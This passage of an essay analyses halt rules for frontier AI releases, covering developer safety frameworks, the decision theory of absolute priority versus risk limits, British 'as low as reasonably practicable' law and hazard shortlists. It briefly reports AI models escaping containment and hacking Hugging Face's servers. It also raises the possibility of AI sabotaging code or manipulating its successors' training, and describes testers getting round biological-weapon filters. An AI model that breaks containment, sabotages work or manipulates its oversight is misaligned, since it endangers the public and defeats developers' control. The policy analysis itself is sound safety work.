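# Halt rules in AI deployment: safety priorities that override schedule and cost

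## What a halt rule is and which AI decisions it governs

A halt rule is a rule, set in advance, that work must stop when a stated condition is met, regardless of delay or expense. Nuclear plants, rocket launches and drug trials operate under such rules, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to write their own.

In AI deployment, a halt rule applies when a safety test goes badly shortly before a launch. The developer can release the model on schedule, release it with some features held back, or wait until the problem is solved. Customers are already expecting the product, and the people who must interpret the test result are often also responsible for the schedule. OpenAI faced this choice in September 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety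 flaws as FTC opens probe*. Under a halt rule, the developer makes the main decision earlier, before anyone knows which launch it will disrupt.

### What a halt competes with

Delaying a model for safety can put large sums at risk. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. A developer with commitments this large is counting on sales of models it has not yet released, so a delay can cost it more than the late model's lost sales.

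Delay also takes research time and weakens a company's competitive position. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing the company's research systems came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused training, without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. Outsiders doubt that safety usually takes priority over these concerns. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four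 firms*.

A hypothetical AI developer plans to release its next model to the general public on 1 March, and each week of delay will cost it $300 million, a little under a quarter of what Anthropic took in per week. Its own employees already use the model. In mid-February, a test suggests that the model could give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, and testers find ways around the filters that should block such help. The engineers think they need four weeks to repair the filters and repeat the test, so waiting would cost $1.2 billion. The company is nearly certain to bear that loss if it waits, whereas the harm from the model might never happen and would fall mostly on other people.

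### Slogans, targets and trade-offs

"Safety first" does not specify any result that would stop work, so everyone at this developer can agree with it in February and still disagree about what to do on 1 March.

A target is more definite because it can be measured, but missing it leads to an explanation rather than a halt. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its progress. If the invented developer had aimed to block 99% of dangerous requests by March and reached 97%, it could report the shortfall and release the model on time.

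An ordinary trade-off weighs the hazard against the cost of delay. Suppose the developer values the harm from one successful attack at $100 billion and believes that four weeks of repairs would lower the probability of an attack by one percentage point. Waiting then avoids $1 billion of expected harm but costs $1.2 billion, so the calculation favours release. If the repairs lower the probability by two points, waiting avoids $2 billion and the calculation favours delay. No test the developer could run in February would distinguish one point from two, and whoever picks the number knows which one keeps the launch date. Anthropic's policy provides for a similar weighing, though without a formula. In its periodic risk reports, the company explains whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

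Once its condition is met, a halt rule requires work to stop regardless of the effects of delay. Someone already weighed those effects, without the pressure of an imminent launch, when choosing how bad a test result had to be to stop work.

### The six parts of a halt rule

A usable rule settles six matters. The right-hand column shows one way the invented developer might have settled them before testing.

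| Part | What it settles | The invented developer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Which source of possible serious harm the rule concerns | The model could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Trigger | Which observable condition sets the rule off | People with basic scientific training get significantly further with the model than without it, and testers can get round the filters |
| Required action | What stops and what may continue | General release stops; repairs and safety tests continue |
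| Decider | Who determines that the trigger has occurred | A named safety officer |
| Waiver | Who may decide to proceed anyway, and how | Only the board, in writing and with reasons |
| Restart condition | What the developer must show before it resumes | Outside testers repeat the test and fail to get round the filters |

A halt rule's hazard and its trigger are easy to confuse. If the hazard is that a model will help a terrorist, nobody can observe that in advance, so the trigger has to be something people can observe, such as volunteers with the model doing better at a set of tasks than volunteers without it. The rule works only as well as the trigger predicts the hazard.

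OpenAI has a halt rule for training and testing. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies the hazard, trigger, action and deciders, but OpenAI did not say who could override a pause or what would end it.

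OpenAI's rule for releases leaves more to judgment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability, meaning one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Leaders therefore have to decide what "sufficiently" means for each model, possibly close to its release date.

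A halt rule should define its waivers as carefully as its triggers. If a rule has no waiver, a chief executive who wants to proceed may do so anyway, and there may be no record that anyone broke the rule. An obscure waiver can mislead readers about how binding the rule is. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many readers took Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause as binding, although a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026.

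### Where AI work can stop

A model passes through several stages before the public can use it, so a halt rule has to state which stage its required action applies to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. External deployment is worth dividing further into limited and general release, because developers often release a model to a small group first.

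Training is the earliest of these points, and a developer can decline to start a run or suspend one partway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Stopping before any customer has used the model can be justified because models in training and testing can already act on computers, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke containment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A thief can also steal a model that its developer never meant to release.

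Internal deployment means use inside the company that built the model. A rule that mentions only "release" does not cover this use, which poses most of the danger for some hazards. Anthropic is concerned that AI systems widely used within AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. For its biological hazard, the invented developer might reasonably let its few thousand employees keep using the model while it repairs the filters, because they are a smaller worry than the whole public. If its February test had instead caught the model sabotaging code, stopping only the public release would leave the main danger in place.

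In a limited release, the developer gives access only to chosen users or withholds particular abilities. OpenAI did this with Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company planned to offer the most advanced of these abilities to a select group of testers first, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated*. A halt rule can therefore block one ability, or one class of users' access, while the rest of a launch goes ahead.

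General release takes two forms. Most leading American developers keep their strongest models on computers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. If a hazard is discovered after release, the developer can tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can prevent further use but cannot take back what users have already learned.

Other developers publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads the file can run it on their own hardware, copy it and pass it on. The download does not include the developer's monitoring and external filters, and a user with modest skill can retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Deleting the original does not remove the copies. A halt rule can therefore work only before publication, and the developer needs its evidence by then. Theft also puts copies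 of the weights outside the developer's control, which is one reason developers protect them during development as well as at launch.

### Safety frameworks

Developers set out most of their halt rules in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. The usual design sets a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of ability, and specifies the safeguards required for a model that reaches it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a process in which a company specifies its thresholds beforehand, commits to particular measures at each, and stands ready to pause development or deployment if those measures are not in place. Under this design, work stops only when a model has reached a threshold and the required safeguards are missing, so a company that prepares its safeguards early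 enough may never have to halt.

The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments but had not published a policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

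Not all of these documents contain a halt rule. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had neither. Meta's wording was among the plainest. It says the company will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated. Such counts go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

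Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the law has started to require them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that both leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. The California law refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so each company initially sets its own limits.

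## Deciding whether a hazard should outrank cost and schedule

A halt rule puts safety above cost once it is triggered, but someone first has to decide how much priority safety gets. The hypothetical developer could give safety absolute priority, set a risk limit, or weigh the danger against the cost of delay. Let p be the probability that releasing the model on 1 March leads to a catastrophe, and q the probability if the company repairs the filters first. H is the harm from a catastrophe in dollars, C is the cost of the delay, and t is the highest probability of catastrophe the company will allow.

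- Absolute priority: delay if q < p, whatever C is.
- Risk limit: stop if and only if p > t.
- Weighing: delay if (p − q) × H > C.

Suppose the engineers now think the repairs will take six weeks, so waiting costs $1.8 billion. Suppose too that the catastrophe is an engineered pandemic, and the company values the harm at $10 trillion rather than the $100 billion it assigned earlier to a single attack. Dividing the cost by the harm gives 0.00018, so weighing the two favours delay if the repairs cut the probability of a pandemic by more than about 1 in 5,600. If the harm were $100 billion, the repairs would have to cut that probability by more than about 1 in 56.

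The three rules can give different results for the same launch. The table shows their results for three possible sets of estimates, with a risk limit of 0.1%.

| Chance of catastrophe now, and after six weeks | Expected harm avoided | Absolute priority | Risk limit | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, falling to 0.02% | $3 billion | Delay | Release | Delay |
| 0.11%, falling to 0.10% | $1 billion | Delay | Stop | Release |
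| 0.0100%, falling to 0.0099% | $10 million | Delay | Release | Release |

A risk limit is not always the cautious choice, because it depends only on how dangerous the model is now, not on how much a delay would help. In the top row, the limit allows the developer to release a model that six weeks of work would make much safer, at a cost well below the harm avoided.

### Absolute priority when nothing is certain

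Absolute priority, which philosophers call lexical priority, is most attractive when outcomes are known. Few people would accept a certain pandemic in exchange for any amount of software revenue, and many dislike putting a price on the deaths at all. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* tries to formalize a similar idea in decision theory for severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change.

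Deciding whether a hazard should outrank cost and schedule is harder when the catastrophe is only possible. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) discussed a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is causing the avalanche on purpose. Someone who holds that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the benefits has to say how likely the skier's innocence must be before the prohibition applies. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extended the argument to every theory that ranks one kind of reason above any quantity of some other good. Such a theory can apply its ranking at any probability above zero, only at certainty, or above some threshold in between.

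Applying the rule at any probability above zero leaves the developer with almost no permitted options, because almost any act has some chance of turning out to be one the rule forbids. Releasing the model might lead to a pandemic, but so might letting employees use it or storing it where a thief could copy it.

Comparing the risks avoids that paralysis. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) gives the example of an official who must decide whether to raise a speed limit and who ranks public safety above the pleasure of driving fast. Each outcome gets separate scores for safety and pleasure, and the official considers pleasure only when the expected safety scores are exactly equal. Raising the limit has a 0.1% chance of a safety loss of 1,000 units, for an expected loss of 1. Keeping it has a 45% chance of a loss of 2, for an expected loss of 0.9. The official must keep the old limit because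 its expected loss is 0.1 units lower, no matter how many drivers would enjoy going faster.

The rule therefore gives an answer, but exact ties almost never happen, so the lower-ranked good hardly ever counts. Suppose the invented developer has finished its repairs, and a seventh week of testing would lower the chance of a pandemic by one in ten billion. The week would avoid $1,000 of expected harm and cost $300 million. Absolute priority requires it anyway, and then an eighth week if that would help at all. Huemer gives the example of a donor who thinks that artistic masterpieces outrank any amount of ordinary welfare. Paying almost anyone to study art has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor would give all the money to art schools and none to the poor.

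If a hazard outranked cost and schedule only when harm was certain, the ranking would never affect a decision, because no developer will know before launch that its model is going to cause a pandemic.

### How permitted risks add up

A risk limit avoids both results by letting work continue when the risk is tiny and stopping it when the risk is large, even if harm is not certain. The main objection is that many permitted risks can add up to one the limit was meant to rule out. If a developer makes 100 releases, each with an independent 0.09% chance of catastrophe, each passes a 0.1% limit, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.9991^100, or about 8.6%.

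When a threshold applies to each act separately, every release in a series can be permissible while the series as a whole is not. Jackson and Smith thought this made thresholds incoherent, and Huemer agrees. It violates the principle that if it is right to do each of two things whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both.

Huemer uses criminal trials to argue against applying the limit to the whole series instead. Suppose a country must not run more than some small risk of punishing an innocent person, and its courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most a thousandth of that limit. Over millions of trials, the courts will still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the limit would forbid the whole court system. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If every jury's verdicts count, the standard of proof must rise with each trial in the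 country. If only a jury's own verdicts count, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%.

The number of acts is less of a problem for AI releases than for trials. If the hypothetical developer expects ten major releases a year and wants to keep total annual risk to 0.1%, it can allow each release a 0.01% risk. That limit is demanding, but the developer could still release models.

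Huemer's question about whose acts count is harder to settle. If twelve developers each keep their risk within 0.1% a year, the public can face a combined risk of about 1.2% a year even though every developer has followed its own rule. A developer can budget its own risk, but dividing a total among competitors requires an agreement or a public authority.

A company can also get under a limit by dividing a danger into smaller parts. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a person who ignores any risk below 1 in 5 million and gives a friend a pill from a pile of ten million, nearly all of them painkillers. If one pill is poisoned, the chance of giving it to the friend is 1 in 10 million, so the person ignores the risk. If ten are poisoned, the chance rises to 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if the person treats each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each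 risk is again low enough to ignore. The invented developer could do the same with pathogens. If its model adds a 0.01% chance of an attack with each of twenty viruses, no single virus exceeds a 0.1% limit, although the total risk is about 0.2%. A usable limit therefore has to cover the whole hazard, and the company has to decide what counts as part of that hazard before it sees the risk estimates.

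Smith's own solution is to treat a risk as negligible only if the outcome would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains ten needs no special explanation, however finely one describes the pills. The test works well as a check on the invented developer, whose testers have already found ways around the filters. A terrorist doing the same would need no special explanation, so the company could not dismiss the possibility merely because its estimate of the probability was low. The test is less useful for setting a limit, because people can disagree about what is "abnormal" as much as they do about probabilities.

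### Which replies to the objection succeed

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend risk thresholds in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* by asking who is entitled to complain. A doctor who treats two patients may have a fairly high chance of harming at least one of them, but each patient faces only their own risk. If the duty is owed to each patient separately, and each risk is below the threshold, the doctor may treat both.

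This reply works when different people bear the different risks. Lee-Stronach's counterexample is a single patient with three illnesses, each needing its own drug. Each drug is safe enough on its own, but the three together are not, so the contradiction returns. Pandemic risk has the same structure because each release exposes the same people. After 100 releases, everyone on Earth has been exposed to the full 8.6% risk. The reply therefore fails for the kind of hazard that a developer would most want a halt rule to cover.

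Huemer has another objection to counting risks person by person. Suppose no individual may face more than a 10% risk of being wrongly killed. A soldier could end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it, killing a million civilians. The limit forbids the shooting but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

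In *Moral Absolutism Defended*, Hawley (2008) proposes that the decision-maker first rule out every option, including combinations of acts, whose risk exceeds the threshold, and then choose among the rest by another standard, such as the best expected result. Lee-Stronach objects that this may leave no options. He imagines thirty patients who each have a 90% chance of responding well to drug A. The chance that all thirty do is only about 4%, so giving everyone drug A is about 96% likely to harm somebody, and a 95% threshold rules it out. Drug B is worse for every patient, and a rule against needlessly risky drugs excludes it too. The doctor then has no permitted treatment, although drug A is plainly the best.

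This objection has less force for halt rules than in medicine. A doctor who does nothing leaves thirty people ill, while a developer can usually keep a model off the market, and that option will normally stay within the limit. Hawley's procedure then gives sensible answers, because the developer rules out the risky release and picks the cheapest safe alternative, perhaps a limited release or a shorter repair. The procedure would fail if waiting were dangerous enough to exceed the limit, for instance because thieves were likely to steal the model in the meantime.

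Lee-Stronach defends thresholds against the complaint that they are arbitrary. He accepts that no single number suits every decision, but argues that the right threshold for each kind is the one that would produce the best expected results if people followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available. He also argues that the contradictions arise only when people don't specify what the threshold applies to. An official who worries about unfair burdens should look at the risk to particular groups. For a danger that threatens everyone equally, such as a nuclear disaster, the official may care only about the overall chance that it happens, whatever the cause.

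That defence works for a practical rule. Once the developer applies its limit to the total chance of a pandemic from all its releases in a year, it no longer gets one verdict for each release and another for the series. Smith shows that regrouping the possible outcomes can still change which of them fall below a threshold, even when each outcome is measured against the most likely one, as in Lee-Stronach's refinement. This is a serious problem for a general theory of rational choice, but a company can deal with it by writing down the grouping in advance and refusing to change it during a launch.

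Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, instead defend absolute priority with ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. In a version from Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 units, and each additional headache cured adds less value, so the total approaches 10 units but never reaches it. Saving a life for certain therefore outweighs curing any number of headaches. But a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life has an expected value of only 0.1 units, so a reliable headache charity worth about 5 units is the better choice.

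Putting a ceiling on how much commercial loss can count gives a consistent answer at every probability and keeps the conviction that no amount of convenience is worth a certain death. It does so by allowing trade-offs when death is possible but not certain, which is the only situation an AI developer will be in. A company using such a ceiling would still weigh a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic against $1.8 billion. The ceiling also brings back a version of the adding-up problem. Lee-Stronach's donor receives a second sum of money and must decide whether to count the headaches already cured. If they count, more cures add only about 0.001 units and the donor should switch to saving lives. If they don't, the second donation should go where the first one went. A developer facing six successive one-week delays would likewise have to decide whether to count the weeks already lost.

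Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. On his view, if a harm that is certain to occur gives a reason of weight W against an act, then a probability p of that harm gives a reason of weight p × W. W can be enormous, so some harms could still be justified only by extreme benefits. I think no other view here better explains what makes a decision right when outcomes are uncertain.

A limit can still be worth having for other reasons, and safety regulators have long combined one with weighing.

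### "As low as reasonably practicable"

In British safety law, whoever creates a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, takes the meaning of the phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. According to HSE's guidance, the court told owners to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, of reducing it. An owner may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Although HSE has built its approach on *Edwards*, SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the modern safety statute.

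The test is a form of weighing deliberately biased toward safety. The developer delays unless C is more than k times (p − q) × H, where k is greater than one, rather than only when (p − q) × H > C. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, but that the allowed ratio rises with the risk. With a k of 10, the developer in the example would have to accept the six-week delay if it reduced the probability of a pandemic by more than 0.000018, or about 1 in 56,000.

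Above a certain level of risk, safety is no longer weighed against cost. This rule grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public from nuclear power. HSE's 1992 nuclear guidance divided risks into three regions, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries.

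HSE puts the upper boundary at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Above these levels, HSE treats an activity as unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. Below 1 in a million per year, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually ask for further reductions. The "reasonably practicable" test matters mainly for risks between the upper and lower levels.

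These limits apply to a year rather than a single act, so an employer cannot meet them by dividing dangerous work into many small jobs. HSE also has a separate figure for large accidents, which avoids the result that troubled Huemer, where a limit on individual risk permits the destruction of a city. HSE regards the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year.

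An AI developer could not simply copy HSE's figures. A 1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills one person in a hundred gives each person a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of dying in it. That only just reaches HSE's limit for individuals, although such a pandemic would kill around 80 million people. The 1 in 5,000 limit is stricter, but HSE chose it for accidents with about a millionth as many deaths. A developer that borrowed the British design would need a much lower limit for a pandemic and a reason for the number it picked.

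### Why a firm rule may do better than case-by-case weighing

Even if Huemer is right that weighing is the correct theory, the invented developer still has to do the weighing in late February, when a modest change in its estimates can reverse the result. Krystal Jackson and colleagues found that there is no agreed method for estimating such probabilities for AI, so nobody could show that a convenient estimate was wrong. Staff could arrive at one without being dishonest, simply by looking harder for mistakes in the estimates that would delay the launch.

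In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, argues for fixed principles because choosing whatever seems to have the best consequences ignores the ways the chooser may be biased, misinformed or manipulated. He recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left open whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" level of risk. A senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine a situation in which they would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues pressed OpenAI to commit to not releasing such models unless it could reduce the risk, and the company did.

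The executive's question was reasonable if safety is just one factor to weigh against cost and schedule, because such a situation is conceivable. But a company that keeps the possibility open will have to judge whether the situation has arrived, and it will do so when it most wants the answer to be yes.

Saunders accepts weighing risks against benefits. He doubts that anyone will understand AI systems well enough to prove that their risks are below an acceptable level, and expects developers to have to make this comparison. He wants people without a conflict of interest to review it, and he wants the benefits to exceed the costs by a wide margin. Benefits 10% above the costs would not justify a serious risk to others, but benefits ten times the costs might, if the company is confident that its estimates are not off by a factor of ten. In the invented case, this tenfold margin gives the same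 threshold as a gross-disproportion factor of 10.

A margin corrects for bias only if the bias is smaller than the margin. Precommitment instead takes the decision away from the people under pressure. The usual illustration is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens because he expected their song to change his mind. A developer that sets its trigger months before the test has less reason to skew the number. Precommitment also changes what people do before the test. Engineers who know that weak filters will stop the launch have a reason to fix them early, and the sales team has a reason not to promise customers a date. If the company can later argue for an exception, both reasons are weaker.

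The value of a halt rule depends on how well executives would judge hazards without it. Suppose the rule is triggered before ten launches, and each stop costs $1.8 billion. Nine are false alarms, and the tenth launch would carry a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. Stopping all ten costs $18 billion. If executives instead decide case by case, and we generously assume they recognise all nine false alarms, they still do worse than the rule unless they catch the dangerous launch at least five times in six. Executives who can do that under launch pressure do not need a halt rule, but a company would have trouble finding out in advance whether its executives can.

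The other argument for firmness is that some mistakes cannot be undone. The developer can still release its model in April if it waits, but it cannot reverse a pandemic. Waiting also gives it time to learn. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the weakness in the filters is harmless and a 2% chance that it adds a 1% risk of catastrophe. Releasing now has an expected cost of $2 billion, close to the $1.8 billion cost of a full six-week delay. But if two weeks of testing would show which case is true, the company can spend $600 million on the test and pay for the remaining four weeks only if the danger is real. Its expected cost falls to about $624 million. The company gets this saving if it follows a rule to stop until it knows, but overlooks it if it only compares launching now with finishing every repair.

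### When the rule itself is wrong

A firm rule cannot account for what its writers failed to foresee. The trigger may measure the wrong thing, perhaps because volunteers who do well with the model in a test could not have done the dangerous work in a real laboratory. The developer then loses $1.8 billion without making anyone safer, and its customers lose six weeks of a useful product. Some of the losses may be as permanent as the harm the rule was meant to prevent. If the model speeds up medical research, the halt may delay a treatment, and people may die who would otherwise have lived.

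A mistaken halt can also add to the danger. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders fix them, and delaying it leaves the flaws unfixed for longer. Holden Karnofsky argues against rigid commitments at AI companies partly because of the risk from competitors who carry on. And if a rule keeps stopping work without good reason, the board will get used to granting waivers and may grant one when the hazard is real.

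With the figures above, a halt rule can save money even if most of the stops it triggers are unjustified. If a justified stop removes an expected loss of $100 billion and every stop costs $1.8 billion, the rule breaks even when about one stop in 55 is justified. This result depends on the assumption that the worst outcome would cost $10 trillion. If it would cost $100 billion instead, a justified stop would save only $1 billion, less than the cost of the delay, and the rule would lose money even if every stop were justified.

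The case for a firm rule is strong only when the harm would be very large and hard to reverse, and the people deciding have reason to underestimate the risk. For a model that sometimes writes bad financial summaries, the developer can release it, watch for errors and correct them, so weighing risk against cost and schedule is better. For the pandemic hazard, the developer can set a yearly risk limit above which work stops regardless of cost, and below that limit delay unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. It should expect to get some details wrong, and can revise the trigger between launches, when it can act on new evidence without also deciding whether a particular product ships. During a launch, anyone who thinks the trigger is mistaken can ask the board for a written waiver.

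## Choosing the short list of AI hazards

A firm halt rule suits only harms that are very large and hard to reverse, so a developer has to decide which hazards those are before it writes any triggers. Suppose its staff propose forty candidates, ranging from an engineered pandemic to wrong tax advice. Most are real problems, but only a few should be able to stop a launch whatever the delay costs.

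### Tests for putting a hazard on the list

OpenAI has published an explicit set of tests. It tracks a capability most closely, with thresholds and planned safeguards, when the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the model to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the model closely follow its potential to cause that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
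- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm on that scale, with those resources or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can repair it.

The biological hazard passes all five. Wrong tax advice fails on severity, and the taxpayer can usually file a correction.

The fixed date in the fourth test matters because comparing each model with 2021 captures the whole increase in what a terrorist could do. If a developer compared each model with last year's models instead, every release might add only a little, while the total grew each year.

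In 2025, a group from the World Economic Forum's council on AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposed a different set of tests in the Forum's *AI red lines*. The group defines a "red line" as a boundary that AI must never cross and looks for three properties in each one. The line should be clear enough that people can define and measure the prohibited behaviour. Violations should be obviously unacceptable, which means that they are severe and that the public agrees they are unacceptable. The line should also apply in every country and context.

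The group applied these tests to nine possible red lines and conceded that some failed. Countries define defamation and discrimination differently, so bans on them are not universal. A ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define clearly, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends to do.

That last result is awkward, since developers list help with such weapons more consistently than any other hazard. A developer that listed only clearly defined hazards would leave out its best candidate for a halt. It makes more sense to choose hazards by severity and irreversibility, and to define the trigger clearly. The invented developer cannot define "effective advice" for every possible user, but it can specify which volunteers will attempt which tasks.

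Some hazards are hard to define by a workable threshold. Anthropic lists AI that automates research, and it has revised that threshold twice since its February 2026 rewrite, in April and in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not. A company that lists such a hazard should expect arguments about whether the trigger has occurred, and should settle as many of them as it can between launches.

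An international ban needs wide agreement, but a company can delay its own product without persuading any government. Agreement among employees still helps, because if most of them consider a halt rule absurd, the company will abandon it after the first expensive halt.

### Banning a use, banning a behaviour and limiting a capability

The same hazard can lead to three kinds of rule. For biological weapons, a government can ban a use by making it a crime to build one with a model's help. A developer can ban a behaviour by requiring that its model never give such help, whoever asks. The developer can also limit a capability by requiring strong safeguards before it releases any model that can give such help.

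Bans on use restrict what people do with AI, and the World Economic Forum group expects governments to enforce them mainly by punishing violations afterwards. Before a launch, a developer has little evidence of a violation to observe, because no customer has yet misused the model. These bans are therefore a poor basis for a halt rule, unless the developer would be the user or is selling to a customer whose purpose it knows.

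Bans on behaviour apply to the AI system even when breaking them would help it carry out a legitimate request. For example, the group says an AI agent must not spy on people through their webcams to complete a task. Developers can look for banned behaviour in tests and in daily use, so a violation can trigger a halt. OpenAI's models had already violated the group's proposed ban on breaking into computer systems when they hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model may act differently outside the test and a user may find a way around its refusals.

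Capability limits deal with what a model could do, even if it has never done it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main thresholds by tracing the foreseeable routes to severe harm and finding the minimum abilities a model would need for each. This gives the developer its earliest warning, but it also stops some models that would never have hurt anyone. Jackson and colleagues point out that a capability is only a source of risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

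For that reason, and because many dangerous abilities also help defenders, most capability limits let the developer proceed once its safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, applies to those that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that have some capacity for subterfuge. Because these conditions depend partly on where a model works, the same model could fall outside the threshold as a customer-service assistant and inside it as a programmer at an AI company. The invented developer, whose staff already use its model, would need to check this hazard again whenever it gave the model new access.

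### What the current lists contain

Campaigners have sought red lines that governments would adopt together. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, encouraged governments to enforce such lines through domestic regulation and international cooperation. A larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, began during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its website reports support from more than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations.

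According to the Wikipedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, the Global Call suggests possible lines, such as a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but does not demand any specific one. This partly explains its broad support, because people who agree that there should be limits can sign it without agreeing on what the limits are.

The table compares the campaign's examples with three developers' lists and with the European Union's code of practice.

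| List | Hazards included | Hazards left out or treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | No separate entry for nuclear or radiological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation |
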